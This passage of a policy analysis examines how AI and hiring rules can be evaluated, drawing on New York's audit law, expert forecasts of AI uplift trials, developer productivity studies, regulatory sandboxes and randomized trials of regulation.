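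The third reason is the statute itself, which the council passed, with a message of necessity from the mayor, before the department asked for comments. The law leaves each employer to judge whether its tool is covered, and an employer that decides it isn't doesn't have to tell anyone. The wording that the Center for Democracy & Technology wanted would still have left employers to decide whether a score was "important or significant".

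The statute also gives employers a reason to hide bad results. Fines for a single continuing violation can reach at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and the risk of any fine has been small. Publishing a ratio of 0.6 could lead to a federal discrimination case that costs far more. Comments on the department's rules could not have removed that incentive, because the department had no power to shield employers from federal law.

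The Cornell researchers suggest defining a covered tool as any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, whatever weight the employer gives it. They also want a single public collection of audit reports. According to Fisher Phillips, state legislators have proposed bills that would close the gap in the definition and let applicants sue employers and tool vendors.

Any of the three reasons would lead to few published reports, so the low count is not evidence for one over another. The department could find out more by choosing employers at random and requiring them to say which tools they use, how they weigh the scores and whether they have commissioned an audit. If many give scores exactly the same weight as interviews, the main problem is the definition. If many are plainly covered but have done nothing, the main problem is enforcement. If many have an audit they never published,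 the main problem is the incentive to hide bad results.

### What the warning was worth

The Center for Democracy & Technology's letter was one among many, and the Chamber of Commerce had asked for the opposite change. By counting letters, the department would have learned only that people disagreed. The Center's letter was useful because anyone could check its examples against the draft. A reader could quickly confirm that the draft would not cover a tool with 40% of the weight if an interview also had 40%.

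It was harder to predict whether employers would take advantage of this, and the department could not find out through hearings and written comments. Before adopting the definition, it could have asked twenty employers to apply it to the tools they already used. Instead it had to choose between two confident predictions of how employers would behave.

The prediction has held up fairly well. Lawyers noticed the way out of the law and told clients about it, and most employers who answered the researchers said the law did not apply to them. But as the critics foresaw, nobody knows how many influential tools fall outside the law, because employers have no duty to disclose this. Tracey's prediction that violations would be hard to uncover is the best confirmed.

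A specific objection could still be wrong. NYU Langone's complaint about a ten-day delay included figures, but the draft let employers give notice in the careers section of their website, and an employer that kept a notice there permanently would apparently have had no reason to delay each application. The Chamber's warning that the rules would reduce the number of candidates businesses could consider remains untested, because neither the Cornell study nor the Comptroller's audit measured that.

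### Changes in 2026

The city has put more effort into enforcement this year but has not rewritten the definition. Timko and Schmidt report that the department, in its reply to the Comptroller, accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better reviews of audits and more use of the city's technology office. It declined to investigate why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. Timko and Schmidt write for a consultancy that advises employers on bias audits, and such firms benefit when employers expect strict enforcement.

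The department also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. In the autumn Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). More staff could find employers that ignore the law, but they could not apply it to tools that its definition excludes.

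The department's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which covers the year to June 2027, lists no planned rules on hiring tools. *Local Law 25 of 2026* requires a study of how algorithms affect the hiring and work of the city's own employees. It uses the 2021 statute's definition of a hiring tool but does not amend that statute. Officials must report within three months of finishing the study, but the law sets no deadline for finishing it.

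Connecticut's law has broader wording and, from October 2027, will cover tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). The Center for Democracy & Technology asked for similar wording in New York. But Connecticut will require employers to give notice rather than commission audits, so its experience will not show how many more audit reports the broader definition would have produced in New York.

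## Expert forecasts checked against trials

The critics of New York's hiring rules predicted how employers would behave, but nobody asked them what share of employers would publish an audit, so their accuracy is hard to judge. A few researchers have asked experts for numerical forecasts before a trial's results came out, then compared the forecasts with the results. The trials tested how AI affects the people who use it, not whether a safety rule works, but the comparisons give some idea of how much to trust an expert's estimate.

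### A laboratory trial and its forecasters

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI and biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt a series of laboratory tasks. Governments and AI companies worry that language models could help untrained people misuse biology, and the tasks represented skills those people would need. The organisers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report that four people with language models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%).

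Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict both success rates. Parry, Williams and colleagues compared the predictions with the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last two columns below are calculated from the medians, and no forecaster gave those figures.

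| | Internet only | With language models | Implied gain | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.25 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Nearly everyone overestimated how well the novices with AI would do. Four of the 77 finished, whereas a true success rate of 27% would have meant about 21 finishers, and the superforecasters' 16% would have meant about 12.

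The trial provides much weaker evidence about the effect of AI itself, because only nine people finished across the two groups. Hong and colleagues estimated that the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The forecasters' implied ratio of 2.25 lies inside that interval, so the trial can't rule out that AI doubled a novice's chances, although it contradicts their forecast of how many novices with AI would finish. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

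By that estimate, the virologists may have been the best judges of AI's relative effect, even though they were far too optimistic about novices in general. How the groups rank therefore depends on which of the two quantities an official cares about. The samples were also small. Parry and colleagues tested four differences between groups and found none statistically significant. The closest was the virologists' higher forecast for the novices with AI (p = 0.065). When the forecasters were repeatedly resampled, superforecasters still gave the lowest medians and virologists the highest in more than 75% of the resamples. The researchers decline to conclude from one noisy result that forecasting skill matters more than subject knowledge. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) likewise left open whether superforecasters can usefully estimate how much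 AI helps with a particular step of a cyberattack.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters saw the results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large outbreak of human origin in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A modest change seems reasonable, since the trial covered only novices. A co-author of the trial wrote for METR (2026) that one of its main benefits was settling how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. That disagreement was wide, with the virologists at 30% and the superforecasters at 8%.

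The forecasters also predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer models, expecting 7% of the AI group to succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These figures may turn out to be too low, as the forecasters may have overcorrected after the first trial surprised them. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with AI in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, whereas 2026 models were more accurate. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI outperformed novices with only the internet, and sometimes experts too, on computer-based biology tests.

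### Forecasts about safeguards

An earlier survey by the same institute erred in the opposite direction. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again assuming AI had reached certain abilities, and again with safeguards in place.

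| Assumption | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two safeguards | 0.4% |

One safeguard required developers to keep the most advanced models on their own servers and make them resist "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions. The other legally required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The 0.4% figure is for both safeguards together, so it doesn't show how much either would achieve alone.

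Most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. AI had probably reached another of the listed abilities too.

Experts underestimated how soon AI would do well on a virology test, but overestimated how many novices would succeed in a laboratory with its help. The two errors are compatible, because a model can answer written questions very well while a beginner who follows its advice still fails. An official who knew only about the virology test might conclude that experts always underestimate AI, and would then have overestimated the novices' success by even more than the experts did.

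The median expert in the first survey said the risk would be about 1.5% once AI matched the virologists. AI had already done so when the institute surveyed the forecasters of the laboratory trial, yet their median was 0.3%, the same as the first group's estimate without that assumption. The second group included different people and was given a slightly broader definition, which also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The later forecasters may have thought the test less important. People may also react more strongly to a hypothetical breakthrough than to the same breakthrough after it has happened.

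### What a conditional forecast adds to a rating

A Likert rating, which records agreement on a scale such as −2 to 2, shows that an expert likes a measure. A conditional forecast also shows how much difference the expert thinks it would make. In the survey on safeguards, experts estimated that AI raises the annual risk of an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people from 0.3% to 1.25%, and that the two safeguards would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 added percentage points, or about 89%. That reduction means at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year, which an official can compare with the cost of screening DNA orders, whereas an average rating of 1.6 for "screening is effective" would not allow that comparison.

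Forecasts can also contradict one another, which makes mistakes easier to find. If C stands for AI reaching the ability and E for an epidemic, the rules of probability require that:

P(E) = P(C) × P(E if C) + P(not C) × P(E if not C)

Someone who puts the chance of an epidemic at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI reaches the ability must think AI is at most 20% likely to reach it, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. That is consistent with expecting AI to reach it after 2030. Someone who thought it 60% likely would have to change one of the other numbers. The check works for an individual's forecasts but not for medians, which may come from different people.

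Conditional forecasts also have weaknesses. The wording "if governments require screening" invites respondents to consider under what circumstances governments would do that. Governments might do it only after a frightening accident, so an honest forecaster could give a higher risk with screening than without it, even if screening does no harm. To isolate a measure's effect, the question has to describe the measure and say that nothing else differs. The question to the 272 Delphi panellists did not describe the measure.

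Waiting to see whether epidemics occur will barely test the forecasts. If 2028 passes without one, a forecaster who said 0.4% will have given that outcome a probability of 99.6%, and one who said 1.25% will have given it 98.75%. The likelihood ratio between them is 1.01, so the outcome would barely favor the lower forecast. The institute's experiment with percentages and odds also showed that small probabilities are the answers most sensitive to format.

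### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Practitioners seem better placed to answer questions about their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, METR, 2025) tested this. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they had known for five years on average, and a random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI.

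Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts had also predicted a speed-up.

The clinicians whose reports roughly matched those of actors posing as patients had an easier question, because they only had to remember what they had done. A developer estimating the time AI saved has to imagine doing the same task without it, which he never observes. Most consultations on safety measures ask for a judgement like the developer's. An engineer may accurately remember that her team ran a check before each release but be quite wrong about what would have happened without it.

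People can learn from doing a task, at least when failure is obvious. In the laboratory trial, participants with AI became less convinced between the second and eighth weeks that it was helping them, while those with only the internet became more convinced that AI would have helped.

### Later results on AI and working speed

The slowdown is no longer a good guide to how AI affects developers' speed. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial, using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new recruits. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR thinks both results probably understate the gain.

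The reason is again selection bias, this time caused by enthusiasm for AI. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks for which AI helps most, and METR decided to redesign it.

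METR (2026) went back to surveying people between February and April 2026, with more careful questions. It asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, separately about speed (how much faster they did their tasks) and value (how much more useful their work became). Speed can rise more than value, for example when a researcher uses AI to build a display of her data that would once have taken a week, but that she would never have thought worth a week. The median reported gain was threefold in speed and between 1.4-fold and twofold in value, depending on the wording.

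METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of these gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value, and METR judged the claims exaggerated in the two cases where it could look at the published work. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The median respondent also recalled a 1.3-fold gain in value for March 2025, when the developers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI. The two results could both be right, since the people and the measure were different, but the mismatch is still a reason to doubt the survey's figures.

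The newest experiment, reported in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), did not ask anyone to work without AI. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because everyone did the same task, nobody could withhold tasks that suited AI. The experiment compares only the two models, so it doesn't measure how much either helps over no AI at all. METR describes it as a pilot, and a single task may favour the newer model more than ordinary research would.

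Evidence from inside companies supports the same conclusion but is harder for outsiders to check. METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

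Developers who say today that AI speeds them up are therefore probably right, but it is less clear whether they are right about how much. This is because, as of May 2026, METR knew of only one study, the 2025 trial, that had both asked people about their gains and measured them in an experiment.

### What social scientists have learned about forecasting

Forecasters judged on a single trial can look inaccurate by chance. Economists and psychologists have collected forecasts for many more experiments, though on subjects other than AI.

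In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard people would work at a task under 15 incentives, some financial and some psychological. The average of the experts' forecasts came close to the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts, as expected from the identity for group error in the discussion of Delphi panels. Experts with more citations, higher rank or experience in similar settings were no more accurate than their colleagues. As a group, the experts predicted the size of the effects more accurately than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the 15 incentives.

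*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) covers all 100 projects that researchers posted on a public forecasting site between 2020 and 2024. The projects received 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, but their average forecast still predicted well which effects would be larger. Academics did slightly better than other people, but expertise in the relevant field didn't help. More confident forecasters tended to be less accurate, which is a problem for any consultation that gives extra weight to people who sound sure.

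A single adviser's forecast is much less reliable than the average of many. In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academics about seven large trials. Only 65% of individuals picked the better of two policies, compared with 50% by chance.

Forecasts can overstate every effect and still put the measures in the right order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts expect three safety measures to cut incidents by 20, 12 and 4 percentage points, and the true cuts are 8, 5 and 1. Multiplying each forecast by 0.4 gives 8, 4.8 and 1.6, which are close to the true cuts. If the same experts then predict a cut of 10 points from a fourth measure, an official should plan for about 4. Statisticians call this shrinking a forecast, and DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend it, along with giving more weight to predictions that are likely to be accurate.

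The extreme version of shrinking forecasts is to predict no effect for every measure. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compared professional forecasts of experiments on exercise, vaccination and government services with simple rules, including one that predicted no effect from any treatment. The rules did at least as well as the scientists. Predicting no effect would also have been more accurate in the laboratory trial, missing the measured difference by 1.4 points, while the median superforecaster's figures missed it by about 9. But officials usually want to know which measure to choose, and a forecast of zero for all of them doesn't help with that.

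Experts can still forecast more accurately than the public. Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026) report in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* that 127 economists predicted the results of a large experiment on education policy far more accurately than a representative sample of 6,200 German households. The advantage seems to come from general familiarity with research, since further specialisation added little in the other studies.

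No comparable record exists for AI safety measures, so nobody knows how much to shrink AI experts' estimates. A factor taken from social science is a reasonable starting point for predicted benefits. It would be a poor correction for predictions of when AI will reach some ability, because the experts in the 2025 survey were too cautious there.

### Calibration and scores

A forecaster is calibrated if the things she calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Calibration can only be checked over many forecasts. It is also not enough, because a forecaster who gives every proposal the average success rate can be perfectly calibrated without helping officials tell which proposals are more likely to work.

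The Brier score measures both qualities at once. For a yes-or-no question it is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The table uses the earlier invented case of 100 proposals, of which 30 work.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Gives everything the average chance | 30% for all 100 | 0.21 |
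| Calibrated and discerning | 60% for 40 proposals, of which 24 work, and 10% for 60, of which 6 work | 0.15 |
| Equally discerning but overconfident | 90% for the same 40, and 10% for the same 60 | 0.186 |

The overconfident forecaster sorts the proposals just as well as the calibrated forecaster, and loses points only by overstating the chances of the good ones. Calibration is fairly easy to correct afterwards if the forecaster has a track record. Correction can't help the forecaster who said 30% for everything, because her answers don't distinguish one proposal from another.

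The score also rewards honesty. If a person believes the chance is q but reports p, her expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The final term doesn't depend on what she reports, so she does best by making p equal to q. But under a simple penalty of |p − o|, someone who believes 60% would do best to report 100%.

Forecasts of quantities such as costs or success rates need other scores. The Social Science Prediction Platform, which supplied DellaVigna and Vivalt's data, averages the distance between each prediction and the true value, after dividing by a standard deviation so that studies are comparable. It ranks only people who have made at least ten numerical forecasts across five studies with results. Parry and colleagues had their forecasters give ranges as well as single values, and scored them on 12 questions with known answers. The top fifth consisted of ten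 superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. Their median estimate for the risk of a large outbreak was 0.18%, against 0.3% for all the forecasters. Twelve questions about one trial are weak evidence for ranking forecasters, and skill at predicting a trial that ends in weeks may not carry over to an epidemic years away.

### Recording forecasts in a consultation

With little extra work, an ordinary consultation could collect forecasts that someone can score later. Each question has to specify a measurable result, a date and a source for the answer.

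| Usual question | Question that someone can score |
|---|---|
| Is the definition of a hiring tool too narrow? | If the city adopts this definition, what share of employers advertising jobs there will have a public audit report four months after enforcement begins? |
| Are third-party audits effective? | In how many of the first 20 compulsory audits will the auditor report a serious weakness that the developer had missed? |
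| Is the new test feasible? | How many working days will the first developer need to complete it? |

If New York had asked the question in the first row, the city could have compared forecasts from the US Chamber of Commerce and the Center for Democracy & Technology with the Cornell search's result of about 5%. It would then know whose estimates to take more seriously next time. It would still not know how many audits a broader definition would have produced, because officials adopt only one version of a rule and forecasts about the rejected version can't be checked.

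Organisers should ask respondents to forecast the result both with and without the measure. In the laboratory trial, the virologists' forecast for novices with AI was wrong mostly because they overestimated how many would succeed without it. Respondents should answer before they see anyone else's figures. They should give a low and a high value as well as a best guess, so that those who know little can show it with a wide range.

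Some questions should resolve within a few months, such as how many firms will sign a code or how many inspectors an agency will have hired by spring, so that officials can see how accurate respondents are before they have to decide. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that some people were consistently more accurate across studies, which suggests that a record on short-term questions is useful. However, the questions that resolve soonest tend to be about adoption and compliance, and a lawyer who predicts those very well may be no better than anyone else at predicting how much harm a rule will prevent.

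Scores also don't remove the incentive to mislead, because a company facing a costly rule may accept a bad score in exchange for a weaker rule. But a forecast of "60 working days" commits the company to more than a complaint about delay does. If the first three tests take ten days each, officials can cite the forecast the next time the company objects.

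## Trying a rule on a small scale before adopting it

Nobody can check a forecast about a rule until someone has tried the rule, but officials can start on a small scale. A few companies can work under a draft for several weeks, or a regulator can let firms test products under supervision. Officials can also apply a requirement to randomly chosen cases and compare them with the rest.

### A draft law for ten start-ups

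A policy prototype is a draft rule that people work under for a trial period, so that its writers can see what goes wrong. Open Loop, a programme that Facebook (now Meta) started and supports, ran one in Europe between September and November 2020. *AI Impact Assessment* (Andrade and Kontschieder, 2021) reports the results.

The draft law covered software that makes decisions or helps people make them. Before using such a system, a company had to assess the risks to people's rights. If the risk was likely to be high, the company had to write an impact assessment describing the system, the quality of its training data, the risks and the planned safeguards. If it couldn't reduce a high risk, it had to consult the regulator.

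Ten start-ups agreed to try this on one of their own products. They included Feedzai, which detects fraud in applications for bank accounts, and Rogervoice, which transcribes phone calls for deaf people. Two others, Unbabel and Reface, took part only in the first week.

The companies read the law in the first week, wrote a simplified assessment in the second and commented on the experience in the third. In the fourth week the organisers gave them a "playbook" with a ten-step method, a list of values that AI might affect, a classification of harms and examples of safeguards. The companies answered surveys on a smartphone app throughout.

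Some of the findings rest on what the companies wrote in their assessments, and others only on what they told the organisers.

| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| The law's text was clear | Companies' opinions |
| Only half the companies were confident that they could comply | Companies' opinions |
| An assessment would usually take 5 to 50 hours | Companies' estimates |
| Every company would change its assessment after reading the playbook | Companies' predictions |
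| Most companies listed technical risks, such as biased data, and overlooked wider effects on society | Their written assessments |
| Most companies did not judge how serious each risk was | Their written assessments |
| Whether any product became safer | Nobody measured this |

The written assessments made the exercise worthwhile. All the companies felt they had a basic understanding of "high risk", but when they applied the term, most gave it a much narrower meaning than it had in the law. In a survey, they would have said the definition was clear. Allegro.ai, which supplies tools for building AI, could not tell which of the law's four roles it had, and ended up assessing an imaginary customer's product.

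The cost figures are weaker because nobody did a full risk assessment and logged the hours it took. The programme lasted six weeks, and Andrade and Kontschieder note that a thorough assessment can take from three months to over a year.

The evidence for the playbook is also mixed. Reading it prompted Evo, which makes pricing software, to consider whether its product limits shoppers' freedom of choice. But every company received the playbook after thinking about its product for three weeks, so some of the new ideas may have come from the extra time. The organisers could have given the playbook to half the companies at the start, though with ten companies they could have detected only a very large difference between the groups. It is also unclear how many companies responded. The published shares of companies that had completed each of the ten steps are all multiples of 20%, which suggests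 that only five companies answered, although rounding could produce the same pattern.

Andrade and Kontschieder proposed several changes to the law's main article. Companies would have to say how serious each risk was, explain why their safeguards were adequate, and show that using the system was legitimate and necessary. The new text also clarified that its list of high-risk situations contained only examples, since some companies had read it as complete. It dropped the term "unfair bias" because readers interpreted it differently. The report describes no second round in which companies worked under the new wording.

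### Whose draft it was

Facebook had a stake in the trial's result. In early 2020 the European Commission had proposed that regulators or outside auditors check high-risk AI systems before release. Facebook replied that companies should assess their own systems and consult a regulator only if a high risk remained. The Open Loop draft put Facebook's alternative into legal language, and Facebook designed the trial with the consulting firm Considerati.

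Andrade and Kontschieder's first recommendation is that lawmakers should choose a procedure like the one they tested over a fixed list of high-risk uses, because the procedure "will do a better job". The trial can't support that comparison, because no company in the programme worked under a fixed list or an outside check. It shows only that a few small firms could carry out part of the procedure.

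As with other statements by interested companies, the findings that go against Facebook's position deserve the most weight. Two such findings could be used to argue for outside checks. Firms that assessed themselves mostly missed the effects on society, and Feedzai worried that the lack of guidance on judging safeguards left companies too much discretion.

The sponsor also influences which problems a programme looks for. According to Open Loop's *How we work*, the organisers first identify requirements that "look unclear, technically unfeasible and costly". This is a good way to find unnecessary burdens, but a safety inspector might start with the requirements that look easiest to evade. In 2025 Open Loop held workshops with more than 120 experts and publicly called on the EU to abandon what it described as a "zero-risk" model of enforcement.

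A bigger programme on the draft AI Act was closer to an ordinary consultation. Over three weeks, 62 people from 53 companies answered questions and did short exercises on an online forum (Andrade and Zarra, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). Most had joined by personal invitation, and Meta offered some of them advertising credits in the next phase. Andrade and Zarra acknowledge that companies the act would affect may have given biased answers.

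Participants thought it unrealistic to require complete and error-free data. They preferred wording that asked for this only to the best extent possible, and the final act uses such wording. But the European Parliament had introduced that wording before the programme asked about it, so its adoption is little evidence that the programme influenced the act. The programme mostly collected opinions on clarity and feasibility rather than testing effectiveness, despite the headline of Meta's announcement, *Testing the EU’s AI Act’s Effectiveness With the Open Loop Initiative* (2023).

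### Regulatory sandboxes

A prototype is used to test a rule, while a regulatory sandbox is mainly for testing products. In a sandbox, companies test something new under supervision and in real conditions before selling it, sometimes with temporary relief from particular laws.

The AI Act requires every EU member state to have at least one AI sandbox, where a company tests a system under a plan agreed with a public authority. The authority writes an exit report at the end. Companies that follow the plan in good faith avoid fines under the act but remain liable for damage they cause. Taking part does not certify that a system complies with the act.

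A law simplifying the AI Act has moved the deadline for national sandboxes from 2 August 2026 to August 2027 and allows the EU's AI Office to set up a sandbox of its own, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. In August 2025, only Spain had a sandbox in operation. Five states were setting theirs up, four had said that they would, and another 16 had not announced plans (Ahern, 2025, reported in European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Ahern, a legal scholar, warns that companies may choose the country whose sandbox is least strict.

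Financial regulation offers older evidence, because Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox for financial firms in 2016. Its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) states that about 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first group were moving towards a wider launch, and that at least 40% had received investment. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) compares firms already in the sandbox with firms that entered in later groups. Entry increased the capital firms raised by 15% and their probability of raising any by 50%. Firms that entered were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

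All of these outcomes benefit firms. Investors may have trusted the firms more because the regulator had examined them, but the figures don't show whether customers lost less money to faulty products or fraud. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Says Two Innovation Services Surpass 2025 Application Total* (2026) reports that applications to two of the authority's innovation services had already passed the previous year's total by mid-2026, but popularity is even weaker evidence of safety than those figures.

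The AI Act has a similar emphasis. Its five stated objectives for sandboxes are legal certainty, sharing good practice, innovation and competitiveness, learning by regulators, and faster market access. Authorities must help companies identify risks and test safeguards, but nobody has to find out whether products from sandboxes cause less harm than others. Outsiders may also see little of the evidence. *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, lets an authority publish an exit report only if the company agrees. The Commission's draft rules of December 2025 would add public annual reports, according to Digital Policy Alert.

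There are signs that evaluation is getting more attention. On 4 December 2026, EU member states agreed on non-binding principles for all kinds of sandboxes, which include guidance on analysing results and encourage joint guidance on evaluation (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). In November, Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, announced a sandbox for digital mental health products that will examine how to evaluate the products' safety measures (MHRA, *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation*, 2026).

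An authority with more suitable applicants than places could choose among them by lot. Two years later, it could compare complaints, errors and injuries per customer between the applicants it accepted and those it turned away, and so learn about harm at little extra cost.

### Drawing lots

When officials choose at random which companies a rule applies to, those companies and the rest differ only by chance at the start. If their results later differ by more than chance would explain, the rule is the likely cause. Officials lose this advantage if they let companies volunteer or if they pick the worst offenders.

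The best example for AI policy comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where large industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, that tested another arrangement. The experiment randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

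Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technicians repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more. The researchers also measured pollution themselves at the end.

The old auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to wrongly report a reading as within the limit. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about 28% compared with the others. The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show whether the random assignment, the central payment, the checks or the bonus mattered most.

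The 2023 survey of AGI lab practices asked whether labs should commission outside audits but didn't specify who would choose or pay the auditor. In Gujarat, those details and the checks seem to have determined whether an audit was worth having. All 473 plants were subject to audits, so counting audit reports would have made the original rule look like a success.

Agencies sometimes choose whom to inspect at random for their own reasons, as California's workplace safety agency did with some firms in dangerous industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but were not inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. The study measured the harm that the inspections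 were supposed to prevent, which few sandboxes do.

Officials who plan to apply a rule to everyone eventually can phase it in by lottery. Suppose a new law requires an audit of each of the 900 companies that use AI to screen job applicants. Officials might randomly assign 300 to comply in January, 300 in July and 300 the following January. During the first year, they could compare the companies already under the rule with those still waiting. A recession or a better generation of software would affect both groups, so it wouldn't distort the comparison.

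Some people will object that a lottery treats similar companies differently. A staggered start partly addresses this objection, especially if the country doesn't have enough auditors for 900 audits in one month. The regulator would still need legal authority to set different deadlines. Companies in the last group might also prepare early, which would make the rule look less effective than it is. Once the rule covers them, no comparison group remains.

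### How many cases a trial needs

A trial that is too small will often miss a real effect. Researchers usually want a trial to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. They also accept a one-in-twenty risk of a false alarm if the measure does nothing. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the approximate number of cases in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

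Here p₁ is the failure rate without the measure and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 comes from the accepted risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the desired power.

If 10% of systems fail in some defined way and a safety check is expected to halve that, the trial needs about 430 systems with the check and 430 without it. The calculation for each group is (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) × 2.8² / 0.05² ≈ 431.

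| Failure rate without the measure | Failure rate with it | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 55 |
| 20% | 10% | 200 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

With only 100 systems in each group, the trial would miss the fall from 10% to 5% nearly three times in four. Opponents could then cite the result as proof that the check doesn't work.

These sample sizes are correct only if the cases are independent. If each auditor examines 25 systems and the results from one auditor have a correlation of 0.1, the trial needs 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4, times as many systems, which is about 1,500 in each group instead of about 430. The same expression appears in the earlier formula for counting correlated opinions.

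### What to randomise when there are few developers

A trial could not usefully randomize the developers of the most advanced models, because there are only about ten. With five in each group, the difference would have to be as large as four failures without the rule and none with it to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Developers also copy and compete with one another, so a rule for one would affect the others. Trials therefore need to randomize something more numerous than developers.

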